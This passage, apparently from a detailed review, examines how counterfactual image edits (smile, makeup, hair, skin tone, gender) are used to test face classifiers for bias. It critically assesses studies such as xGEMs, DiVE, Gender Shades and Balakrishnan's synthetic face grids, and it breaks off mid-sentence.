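| Biased, edited to smile | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75 points |
| Biased, edited not to smile | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67 points |
| Balanced, edited to smile | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4 points |
| Balanced, edited not to smile | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0 points |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier. They also changed it in 7% to 15% of cases for the balanced one, whose accuracy hardly differed between men and women. This is the best available estimate of how often the methods change gender with little contribution from the classifier. For xGEM+ the rate is 13% to 15%, close to the 17% from the original search on the ordinary hair-colour classifier. The two figures come from different labels and different autoencoders, and hair colour may be harder to separate from gender than smiling is. Still, a good part of the 17% could come from the search method rather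 than the classifier.

Another problem with the results for Progressive Exaggeration is that, according to Rodríguez and colleagues, the method's generator is trained on the same photographs as the classifier it explains. If those photographs include no smiling women, the generator may well produce a man when it is used to add a smile, even if the classifier ignores gender. The biased and balanced rows therefore differ in their generators as well as their classifiers. DiVE doesn't require the generator to be trained on the classifier's training data, so its comparison is cleaner.

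People had trouble seeing the changes. Singla and colleagues showed online workers series of edited faces and asked whether the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender were. The workers chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the series from the biased classifier and for none from the balanced one. Singla and colleagues say that the difference is much clearer when the same face appears in both versions side by side, but concede that a tester in practice would have no unbiased classifier to compare with.

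### When biased data do not produce a biased classifier

Singla and colleagues assumed that a good test should give the biased classifier as high a score as possible. Rodríguez and colleagues object that this is "not entirely true", because a classifier trained on biased data may not fully adopt the bias. Even if every smiling person in its training data was a man, a network could learn to detect smiles from the mouth. A test that showed this network relying heavily on gender would be wrong.

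They therefore measured the bias directly, as the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, separately for smiling and non-smiling faces. These gaps, shown in the last column of the table, confirm that the first classifier had learned a strong bias. Rodríguez and colleagues call them the "ground truth" and judge each method by how close its results come to them.

This check is an improvement, but the two quantities need not match. Suppose a classifier labels a man as smiling even if his smile is slight, but a woman only if hers is broad. If everyone in the test photographs smiles moderately, it gets every man right and every woman wrong, a gap of 100 points. A search could still flip its decision on each woman by broadening her smile, and the confounding metric would be zero. The 12% to 36% for the biased classifier therefore doesn't prove that the methods missed more than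 half of the bias. The comparison is also uneven, because the figures for Progressive Exaggeration are identical to those in the original paper and so probably describe Singla's classifiers, while the gaps describe the ones that Rodríguez and colleagues trained.

The example points to a general weakness of decision-change tests. The search makes whatever change most easily flips the label, and for a decent smile classifier that usually means changing the smile. Rodríguez and colleagues call such results trivial because they are unsurprising. DiVE estimates how strongly each of the 128 numbers in the latent code affects the classifier's output. It can then block changes to the most influential ones, which probably encode the target label, so that the search has to change something else.

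One experiment on a classifier of young and old faces measured how often a method changed the classifier's answer while a separate network still gave the face its original label. The figure was 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, 19% for xGEM+, 44% for basic DiVE and 51% for the DiVE version that blocks groups of influential numbers. The choice of method alone can therefore raise the number of suspicious results tenfold. The separate network's labels are also open to doubt, because when 20 people labelled edited faces, their answers correlated only weakly with the network's, at between 0.17 and 0.37 depending on the method.

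Blocking one route at a time also brings the method closer to the goal set out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. That goal is to produce several edits per photograph, each changing a single concept, that together cover every feature the classifier uses. A tester who sees only one edit per face learns about one sufficient change and may never see the others.

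### Hair colour in a gender classifier

In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) tested the reverse case, a gender classifier that may rely on hair colour. They used an existing face editor with 13 adjustable attributes, including blond hair, eyeglasses, age and gender itself. Their program tries many combinations of settings and keeps those that best balance a realistic face, a wrong answer from the classifier, and small changes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester without access to gradients could use it.

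For a classifier trained on all the data, the search repeatedly made men's hair blond to get "female" and darkened women's hair to get "male". Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser then removed every blond woman from the classifier's training data, left the face editor unchanged, and ran the search again. In their example of a man, the classifier's confidence that he was male fell sharply even in versions without blond hair. In their example of a woman, hair colour still seemed to have some effect, but changes to her fringe and age had more.

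They conclude that the method can uncover hidden bias. Their evidence is a few example faces, with no flip rates, so it is hard to know how typical the change was. The second training set also doesn't make hair colour irrelevant. With the blond women removed, every blond person left in the data is a man, so a classifier could learn to treat blond hair as a sign of being male. Making men blonder would then not help the search. Fewer blond edits could therefore mean that the classifier had stopped using hair colour or that it had started to associate blond hair with men. Only about one in a hundred of the remaining photographs showed a blond man, so the first explanation may be the better one. An attribute-change test that lightened everyone's hair and counted flips in each direction could show which is correct.

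### Biases of known size

Training on skewed data always leaves some doubt about what the classifier learned. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, removed the doubt by adding a bias with arithmetic. They took a ready-made smile classifier and a ready-made classifier for arched eyebrows, and defined a new one:

biased score = smile score + 0.3 × arched-eyebrow score

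To test a classifier, they calculate the gradient of its score with respect to the latent code and move the code in the direction that lowers the score. They stop when the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. They then run other classifiers, which act as attribute checkers, on the face before and after, and calculate

relative change = (change in the checker's score) ÷ (change in the tested classifier's score)

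A value near 1 means the two scores fell by about the same amount, 0 means the checker's score did not change, and a negative value means the scores moved in opposite directions. The "before" picture also went through the autoencoder, which fixes one of the gaps in the xGEMs experiment.

On the example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one, so the test clearly detected the added bias. But relative change measures how far an attribute moved during the search, which can differ greatly from how much it contributed to the decision. If the biased score falls by 1, the eyebrow score falls by 0.97, and the formula multiplies that by 0.3. Eyebrows therefore contributed about 0.29 of the fall, and the smile contributed the other 0.71.

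Cohen and colleagues also compared many pairs of ready-made face classifiers, using 400 images per label. The labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training data, but changing a face to shift one classifier's prediction had little effect on the other's. This supports the warning from Rodríguez and colleagues that a correlation in the data need not end up in the classifier. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the data, yet the relative change was large. Cohen and colleagues attribute this link to the classifier, but the autoencoder might also have produced it, if it tends to alter the mouth when it sharpens a nose.

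A checker can also rely on the same irrelevant features as the tested classifier. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give lower scores to pictures of a beach. If the search adds a beach to lower the cow score, the chicken score falls too, and a tester might conclude that the cow classifier uses chickens. The risk is high in their experiment because all their face classifiers use the same network and differ only in the last layer. They suggest using several checkers for each attribute, trained on different collections.

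They then tried the measure on networks with a bias from training. In Waterbirds, a collection that Sagawa and colleagues built, waterbirds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Cohen and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two that other researchers had trained to resist the bias. Accuracy here is the chance that the network gives a random waterbird a higher score than a random land bird, on pictures chosen so that the background misleads:

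| Training method | Relative change in the water score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the most errors | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples the network first got wrong | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The relative change ranks the three networks in the same order as their accuracy, which is encouraging, though three is a small sample. Group DRO's 0.25 raises the zero-point problem again. That network resists misleading backgrounds well, yet its relative change is only about a third lower than the ordinary network's. It may still use the background a good deal, or the generator may be unable to change a bird without changing the water behind it. Cohen and colleagues admit that their generator had difficulty with birds.

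For blond hair and "male" in CelebA, the relative change was −0.052 with ordinary training, so a 0.6 fall in the blond score came with a rise of only about 0.03 in the male score. The 17% from *xGEMs* is mostly due to black-haired men. Among blond people, the ordinary classifier in *xGEMs* changed gender in only 5.4% of cases. The two measures use different units, but both suggest a weak effect when the search starts from blond hair.

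More recent experiments vary the strength of the planted bias to see whether a test's result rises with it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) pastes pictures of clothes onto unrelated backgrounds and adds one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that goes with the item, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. The baselines are a version with no shortcut and one in which the shortcut matches 10% of the time, as it would by chance with ten kinds of item. A tester can remove a coloured square exactly, without using a generator that might change something else. The signs of gender in a face are much harder to isolate, so a test that works on squares may not work on faces.

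Planted biases are also useful for checking tests that don't edit pictures. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks at how a single training step would change the concepts inside a network after a mistake. Correcting a missed example of a class tends to strengthen the shortcut concept, while correcting a false report of the class tends to weaken it. This pattern is much weaker for concepts that are real evidence for the class. The method needs no labels for the biased attribute, but checking that it had picked out the right concepts required known biases.

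*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) combines several of these safeguards in a more realistic setting. It trains classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, at ten levels of correlation between the disease and the view from which the X-ray was taken, from 0.50 to 0.95. It then compares each classifier's prediction for the original image with its predictions for a version in a different view and for a control image altered at random without the generator. This test reveals shortcuts that accuracy figures missed. The paper also trains classifiers on edited images to make them less sensitive to the view, and tests them with images from a different generator, because a classifier might otherwise pass merely because it had adapted to the first generator's edits.

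## Experiments that edit one feature of a face

Most of the tests on planted biases were decision-change tests. Denton and colleagues instead ran attribute-change tests on an ordinary smile classifier whose biases nobody knew in advance.

### Moving along a makeup direction

Their test begins with a random latent code z, which the generator G turns into a face, G(z). The smile classifier gives that face a score, f(G(z)). Adding the makeup direction d to z produces a second face, G(z + d). They had learned d from 800 photographs with the heavy-makeup label and 800 without it, fitting the boundary between the two sets to 80% of the photographs' codes and checking it on the rest.

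Smiling is correlated with several other labels in CelebA. If more of the people with makeup were smiling than of those without it, the makeup direction would also partly capture smiling. Moving a face along it would then change the mouth, and a smile classifier should respond to that. Denton and colleagues therefore made smiling equally common in the two sets of photographs. They also balanced the "male" label to keep other features correlated with gender out of the makeup direction.

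In this notation, the signed average change in the score is:

score sensitivity = average of [ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

For the labels, let y(x) be 1 ("smiling") if the score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise:

classification sensitivity = average of [ y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z)) ]

The paper describes classification sensitivity as the likelihood of a flip in either direction, but opposite flips cancel in its formula. Denton and colleagues also measure each direction separately, as a share of the faces that could flip that way. Suppose the classifier labels 600 of 1,000 faces "smiling" and 400 "not smiling", and adding makeup flips 80 of the 400 to "smiling" and 60 of the 600 to "not smiling". The classification sensitivity is only 2%, because the net change is 20 faces, but 20% of the faces labelled "not smiling" flip, compared with 10% of those labelled "smiling".

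The effects were larger for faces whose original score lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Flips should be more common there because a small change in score is enough to cross 0.5. The scores also moved further, probably because networks of this kind squeeze a raw number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to the raw number raises a score of 0.50 to 0.62, but a score of 0.98 only to 0.99. A test on mostly borderline faces will therefore give a higher flip rate.

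Flips could also happen because the classifier behaves erratically on generated faces. To check for this, Denton and colleagues took pairs of faces that the classifier had labelled "smiling" and generated new faces from points on the straight line between their codes. The classifier labelled 98% of the new faces "smiling", and the same check on "not smiling" faces gave the same result. Its decisions are therefore fairly stable as the code changes. But the check can't show what the makeup edit changes, because that edit moves a face's code in a different direction from the line between two faces with the same label.

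### Two explanations for a flip

When adding makeup flips the classifier's decision, the classifier may be responding to the makeup or, because of entanglement, to something else that the edit changed. Denton's makeup edits often also changed the style or colour of the hair.

Whether an extra change counts as a mistake depends on the attribute being edited. When researchers made faces look older, the hair often turned grey or disappeared, which they considered appropriate because grey hair is part of looking old. The same change would be a mistake in an edit that adds makeup, because makeup doesn't involve hair.

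To separate the two explanations, they proposed asking people what else had changed:

perception sensitivity = average of Perceive(G(z), G(z + d))

Here Perceive is a person's judgement of how much a second attribute, such as hair colour, differs between the two faces. If people only answer yes or no, the result is the share of pairs in which they see a difference. Denton and colleagues left a large study of this kind for later and inspected the faces themselves. In many edits, including those for makeup, blond hair and beard shadow, they saw no change in the mouth, yet the classifier still responded. This is decent evidence that something other than the smile affected the decision. It doesn't show that makeup did, because the hair had often changed too.

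A later experiment suggests that researchers should also check whether an edit has changed the mouth. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) moved a face along a learned makeup direction in a similar way, using a newer generator and another smile classifier. The edit accidentally changed the face's shape and expression too. They then edited faces by hand, mixing in features from reference faces of the same apparent gender and a similar age. With the mouth almost unchanged, more makeup still pushed the classifier towards "smiling", and darker skin pushed it towards "not smiling".

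The error rates of Denton's classifier on real photographs are consistent with the makeup result. Among people who were not smiling, it wrongly labelled 19.0% of those with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. Kirchler and colleagues show only a few faces, give no flip rates, and concede that skin colour and lighting are hard to tell apart, but the two classifiers still seem to be biased in the same direction.

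Editing gender would make the problem of extra changes much worse, because a direction learned from the "male" label would alter many features at once. Denton and colleagues also worried that publishing such pictures would suggest that men and women should look a certain way, so they did not edit gender.

### Pale skin and "attractive" faces

Denton's latent codes don't encode causes, so the generator doesn't distinguish the accidental link between makeup and hair from the effect of age in turning hair grey. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) tried to fix this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* by adding a causal model of the attributes.

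Their generator receives a list of attributes, such as hair colour and pale skin, separately from the latent code. An encoder estimates the code from the photograph and its attributes. The tester then changes one attribute, and the causal model updates any others that depend on it. In one version, making someone older can also make their hair grey. Finally, the generator combines the new attributes with the original code. These are the abduction, action and prediction steps of counterfactual fairness.

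They tested a classifier that predicts CelebA's "attractive" label, starting from 10,000 test photographs and leaving out any that already had the attribute. (Like Denton and colleagues, they did not edit gender.) The last column gives the change in the share of faces labelled "attractive", in percentage points:

| Edit | Flip rate | Flips towards "attractive" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.9 |
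| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.1 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | +0.5 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +1.8 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +15.8 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +16.4 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −2.0 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +7.3 |

Brightening the picture flipped more decisions than giving people black hair and pale skin. The flips from brightening went equally in both directions, whereas 94% of the flips from black hair and pale skin went towards "attractive". A tester who looked only at flip rates would miss this difference and might conclude that skin colour mattered no more than exposure. Black hair alone had little net effect, so most of the change must come from the skin, or from something the generator changed along with it. The brightness result also makes it less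 likely that the classifier simply favours lighter pixels.

According to the paper's text, 74% of the flips for blond hair and pale skin went from "attractive" to "not attractive". The paper's table gives the opposite direction and is probably right, because its positive net change is consistent only with that direction.

Dash and colleagues call a net change significant if it exceeds 5 points, which is a judgement about size and not a statistical test. The 4.1-point change for brown hair falls below that threshold, but with thousands of photographs it is far too large to be due to chance.

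Changing hair or skin colour was not supposed to change any other attribute, so the result depends mostly on the generator and little on the causal model. If pale skin is correlated with youth or femininity in CelebA, making skin paler might also have made faces look younger or more feminine. People could not distinguish the edited faces from unedited reconstructions, but this shows only that the two looked equally realistic. The classifier may have learned its preference from the people who labelled the photographs, but it has the preference either way.

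### Diffusion edits with human filtering

Diffusion models made it possible to edit a real photograph by typing an instruction. Jung and colleagues used one called InstructPix2Pix to build two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. (LFW, or Labeled Faces in the Wild, is another collection of face photographs.) They gave the model the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman".

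The experiment began with 720 edited pairs from CelebA, balanced by sex and blond hair, and 632 from LFW, balanced by sex and smiling. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, and 720 is four times 180, so the CelebA pairs probably include all of them. Five people then judged each pair as correct or incorrect, using the list of sex-related features and checking whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. Only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs got the minimum of three "correct" votes needed to be kept. About two-thirds of the CelebA edits and three-quarters of the LFW edits failed.

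Another five people checked the surviving pairs:

| | Pairs kept | Sex changed correctly | Other attributes preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-CF | 230 of 720 | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| LFW-CF | 144 of 632 | 98.6% | 93.8% |

The last column averages three attributes: blond hair, grey hair and smiling. Even with a score of 96%, the errors could explain many of the flips, because flips are also rare. An ordinary blond-hair network flipped on 10.3% of the CelebA pairs, or about 24 of them. If blond hair changed as often as the average attribute, it changed in about nine pairs, and a flip in any of those could be a correct response to different hair. If all the errors concerned blond hair, which the average allows, it changed in about 28 pairs. Some of these errors may be disagreements about borderline hair colours, which are common in CelebA.

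The filter also changed which faces were in the test. For CelebA, it rejected 80% of the edits that started from men and 57% of those that started from women. About two-thirds of the surviving originals must therefore show women, and the flip rate mostly describes what happens when a woman's face becomes a man's. (For LFW, the paper gives rejection rates of 69% and 70%, which would leave about 190 pairs rather than 144, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

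The list also allowed makeup to change. Blond hair tends to appear with heavy makeup in CelebA, so some of the flips may be due to makeup rather than the shape of the face.

With only 230 pairs, chance matters too. For a flip rate of 10%, or 23 flips:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 230) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 6.1% to 13.9%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate when flips are rare, gives 6.8% to 14.6%. Narrowing the interval to within one percentage point of the estimate would take about 3,500 pairs, fifteen times as many.

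Jung and colleagues averaged their results over four training runs, whose flip rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which faces happened to be kept, because all four networks were tested on the same 230 pairs. When two networks are tested on the same pairs, the difference between their flip rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

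For their separate test of hair length, they painted rough strokes on 160 photographs instead of using instructions. They used the colour of the hair to lengthen it and the colour of the background to shorten it. A diffusion model then turned the strokes into a realistic picture, changing only the painted area. This protects the rest of the face well, but it takes manual work and suits hair better than jaws.

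### Changes that nobody asked for

Text-guided editors have improved since then, but they still change features they weren't asked to change. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), the largest study so far with about a million images, tested six editors on instructions about hair, accessories and pose. A language model recorded eight features, including hair colour, beard and glasses, before and after each edit. On average, 100 instructions produced about 25 unrequested changes. On CelebA faces, the best editor made about 14 per 100 instructions and the worst made 64.

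Some of these changes would ruin a test of a hair-colour classifier. When asked for a bob or for straight hair, several editors also turned the hair brown. A tester who wanted to know whether hair length affects the label "blond" would see the label flip even if the classifier responded only to colour. The real number of unwanted changes may be higher, because the eight features don't include makeup, expression or the shape of the jaw. The count is also rough, since the language model agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time.

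The editors made more unrequested changes to men's faces than to women's, particularly those of dark-skinned men, and usually more to older faces than to young ones. If a tester adds glasses to every face and finds more decision flips among men, the classifier may treat men differently, or the editor may have altered their faces more.

Unintended changes to skin colour are a particular risk. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned skin, but 62–71% of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. With a classifier like the one Dash and colleagues tested, almost any such edit could produce flips towards "attractive", and the tester would attribute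 them to whatever the instruction had mentioned. The instructions were deliberately socially loaded, so simpler edits may lighten skin less.

Describing the person's skin, face and hair in the instruction reduced unwanted changes of race. For one editor, the score for these changes fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people, but by only 0.06 for White people, whose apparent race had rarely changed without the description.

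In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the face. They took 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, while instructing the editor to preserve the clothes, pose, background and expression. The intended race and gender were both visible in 97.9% of the results. That figure doesn't measure what else the edits changed, so they also checked whether slight changes of expression, or a mismatch between face and body, could explain their results. They repeated one of their tests with other editors and found similar patterns. This is a useful precaution, although several editors may share a fault, such as lightening skin.

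Changing one component of a code at a time, as Bender and colleagues do, avoids some unwanted changes, but the component's name can be wrong. In a test on pictures of railway carriages, one component was automatically labelled "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it responded only to a view straight down a receding track, not to rails in general. A "makeup" direction could be misnamed in the same way.

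### Controls for a sound test

The most basic control is to run the whole editing process without changing any attribute. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives this control from the theory of causation, in which setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing else. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures any departure from this as the pixel difference between the photograph and its unedited reconstruction. It also measures how well an editor can reverse its own edit.

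Counting the decisions that flip between a photograph and its unedited reconstruction is more informative for testing a classifier than comparing their pixels. If reconstruction alone flips 5% of decisions, a 10% flip rate after editing is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the attribute. Dash and colleagues compared each edited face with its reconstruction, so they didn't count flips caused by reconstruction as effects of the edit. A tester using a text-guided editor can run a similar check by requesting a feature the face already has. An editor that always returned the original photograph would cause no flips in either check, so the tester also needs a way to confirm that edits change the attribute.

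A reconstruction can't show how the classifier reacts to harmless changes, so the test also needs an edit of an unrelated attribute. For the "attractive" classifier, just mirroring the picture flipped 7.3% of decisions. Suppose changing sex flips 10% of decisions and adding glasses flips 7%. If each edit were tested on a separate set of 230 faces, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same faces for both edits usually gives a more precise comparison. Even glasses may not be neutral, because an editor might add certain types more often to certain groups. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) raises this concern.

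A tester can also compare how different classifiers respond to the same edits. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, edited pictures of skin lesions and trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which carry no information about melanoma. Statistically significant responses to the edits appeared even among these classifiers. Real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly to one edit, which was meant to add pigmentation, after adjusting for the different scales of their scores. That comparison is better evidence than statistical significance alone, though the edit also changed other features of the lesion.

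They also trained classifiers to detect one known feature, to see whether the test would find it. Their first attempt failed because the pictures with and without the feature, a bluish-white veil, differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. After they matched the pictures on the other features, the test identified the right feature in all 16 new classifiers.

People should check the edited pictures, because automatic checkers can overrate the edits. On the same 500 portraits, the language models that Seo and colleagues used rated the success of the edits between 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the editor, while human raters gave between 3.0 and 4.1. The models also reported more skin lightening than people did. For a hair-colour classifier, the raters should above all check whether the hair colour has stayed the same, without knowing which decisions flipped.

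The confidence interval for a flip rate should reflect the number of original photographs. Chen and colleagues have 480 edited pictures but only 48 originals, and ten versions of one photograph are likely to give similar results. They calculated some of their intervals by repeatedly drawing original photographs at random, each with all its versions. For a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error would be 2.7 points with 480 independent pictures, but 8.5 points if all ten versions of each photograph always flipped together.

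## Comparing error rates on real photographs with controlled changes

Most evidence of bias in face classifiers comes from unedited photographs. Researchers collect pictures of real people, run the classifier and compare its error rates for different groups. This can reveal a gap between groups, but it can't isolate the cause because nothing in the pictures changes. Gender classifiers fail most often on darker-skinned women, a well-known gap that researchers have studied using both unedited photographs and controlled changes. Several teams have tried to find out whether skin tone is the reason.

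### The parliament portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each person one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped these into three lighter and three darker types. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers got wrong:

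| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would be the share of "female" answers that were wrong. Its other figures fit only if the rate is the share of women whom the classifier called men, and likewise for men.)

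Picture quality could have caused the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people of many skin types. The classifiers still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned women or men. The South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as 12%, which is still half the lowest rate for darker-skinned women.

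Later classifiers had the same weakness. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested products from Amazon and Microsoft and an open-source classifier on another collection of faces, and all three were least accurate for African-American women. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained five networks on a collection with about 6,100 Black women and 6,100 Black men. All five did worst on Black women, and this can't be because the collection had fewer Black women than Black men.

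The audit showed that these products worked much worse for one group of real people, but it did not determine why, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

Finding the cause of the gap in error rates requires the photographs, which are now harder to get. In *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) announced that it would stop distributing the portraits, many of which European privacy law protects, and release the classifiers' original answers instead. These answers are enough to recalculate the gap, but not to test whether editing a face changes a classifier's decision.

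### Changing skin tone alone

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled their own version of the collection, with 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments. Most of them worked at IBM, and they tested IBM's product as it stood in August 2018. It misclassified 17.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women and no more than 1.5% of any other group.

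They found that light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue. They could therefore change skin tone by arithmetic, without a generative model, which can change other attributes at the same time. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. The other, which looked more natural, rearranged the brightness values to match the pattern of a lighter or darker face. For each woman, they compared the classifier's original score with its average score over several edited versions.

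Lightening the skin corrected the label for 5 darker-skinned women with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women caused no errors with the first method and 2 with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

This slightly understates their result. Nine women are only 4% of the 212, but the classifier had misclassified only about 37, so lightening corrected up to a quarter of the errors. The net gain may be smaller, because the paper doesn't report how many labels became wrong after lightening. Even with all nine corrections, the error rate would be about 13%, compared with 1.5% for lighter-skinned women, so most of the gap must have another cause.

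The edits also can't test every way skin tone might cause errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often suit lighter skin, and that an underexposed picture loses information. Brightening the picture later doesn't restore the lost detail. If skin tone caused errors through poor exposure, these edits would miss much of the effect, just as changing an entry on a form doesn't change what led to the entry.

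### Hair length as a suspect

Most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, so Muthukumar and colleagues labelled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the classifier's accuracy:

| | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Hair length is clearly correlated with accuracy, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. By these figures, the classifier was right about 80% of darker-skinned women and 95% of lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair too, and accuracy for each combination of skin tone and hair length stayed the same, the classifier would be right about 84% of them. The difference in hair length would then explain about 4 points of the 15-point gap.

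Muthukumar and colleagues couldn't edit hair convincingly with the tools of 2018, so they cropped it out and trained new classifiers on features of the face alone. The new classifiers were still 14 to 20 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned ones, and the researchers concluded that hair length does not drive the gap. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it doesn't rule out that IBM's product relied on hair, because a classifier trained without hair has to rely on something else.

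To find out what else mattered, they looked for the smallest part of each picture that would still get the same label on its own. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. They suspect that classifiers trained mainly on women of European descent learn lip and cheek shapes that are less typical of women of African descent. The search used another network, a small one trained on CelebA, so its results are weak evidence about IBM's product.

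### Grids of synthetic faces

Generative models soon made it possible to edit hair as well. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, built sets of matched faces called transects. Each transect was a grid of eight versions of one synthetic face, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

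They began with 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. Paid online workers rated the faces, and the researchers used the ratings to find a direction in the latent code for each attribute. These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. To prevent this, they removed the overlap from each direction. With two attributes and directions of length one, the calculation is:

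new hair direction = hair direction − (overlap × gender direction)

The overlap is the dot product of the two directions. If it is 0.6, a step of 1 along the old hair direction also moves the estimated gender by 0.6. Removing the overlap is called orthogonalisation, and a step along the resulting new direction leaves the estimated gender unchanged. With more attributes, the same procedure removes the overlap with each of the others.

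To make a grid, the program moved a random code to the point where skin tone, hair length and gender were all neutral. From there it stepped in both directions for skin tone and gender. For hair length it stepped only towards shorter hair and used the neutral, medium length as the longer version. A thousand grids gave 8,000 pictures.

Balakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the edits had worked by having five workers rate every picture for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. In one case the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the workers saw a man, so the correct answer became "man". The project needed 520,000 ratings, including those for the first 5,000 faces. They took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

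The researchers then removed pictures that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was unclear, leaving 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers, to match the parliamentarians, leaving 5,335. These removals make the labels more reliable, but they leave only about five pictures per grid on average, so many faces no longer have all their matched versions. They also exclude faces of ambiguous gender, on which a classifier may be especially likely to fail.

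One network was trained on CelebA and another of the same design on FairFace, a more racially balanced collection. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. On the synthetic faces, changing skin tone made no consistent difference. Both networks made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

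### When a coefficient is a causal effect

The edits still changed some attributes by accident, so Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates each attribute's contribution to errors while holding the other recorded attributes fixed:

log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as short hair, and 0 otherwise. A coefficient β of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% error rate to 23%. Short hair and long hair each have a coefficient, so the effect of switching between them is the difference between their coefficients.

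Balakrishnan and colleagues plot the coefficients as bars on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5 but don't print the values. The bars for facial hair are the longest, followed by those for gender, hair length and makeup, and then old age. The two bars for skin tone are the shortest of the 17, and the researchers call the effect of skin tone negligible.

The paper says that a coefficient measures a causal effect only under three conditions, and its own results put each of them in some doubt:

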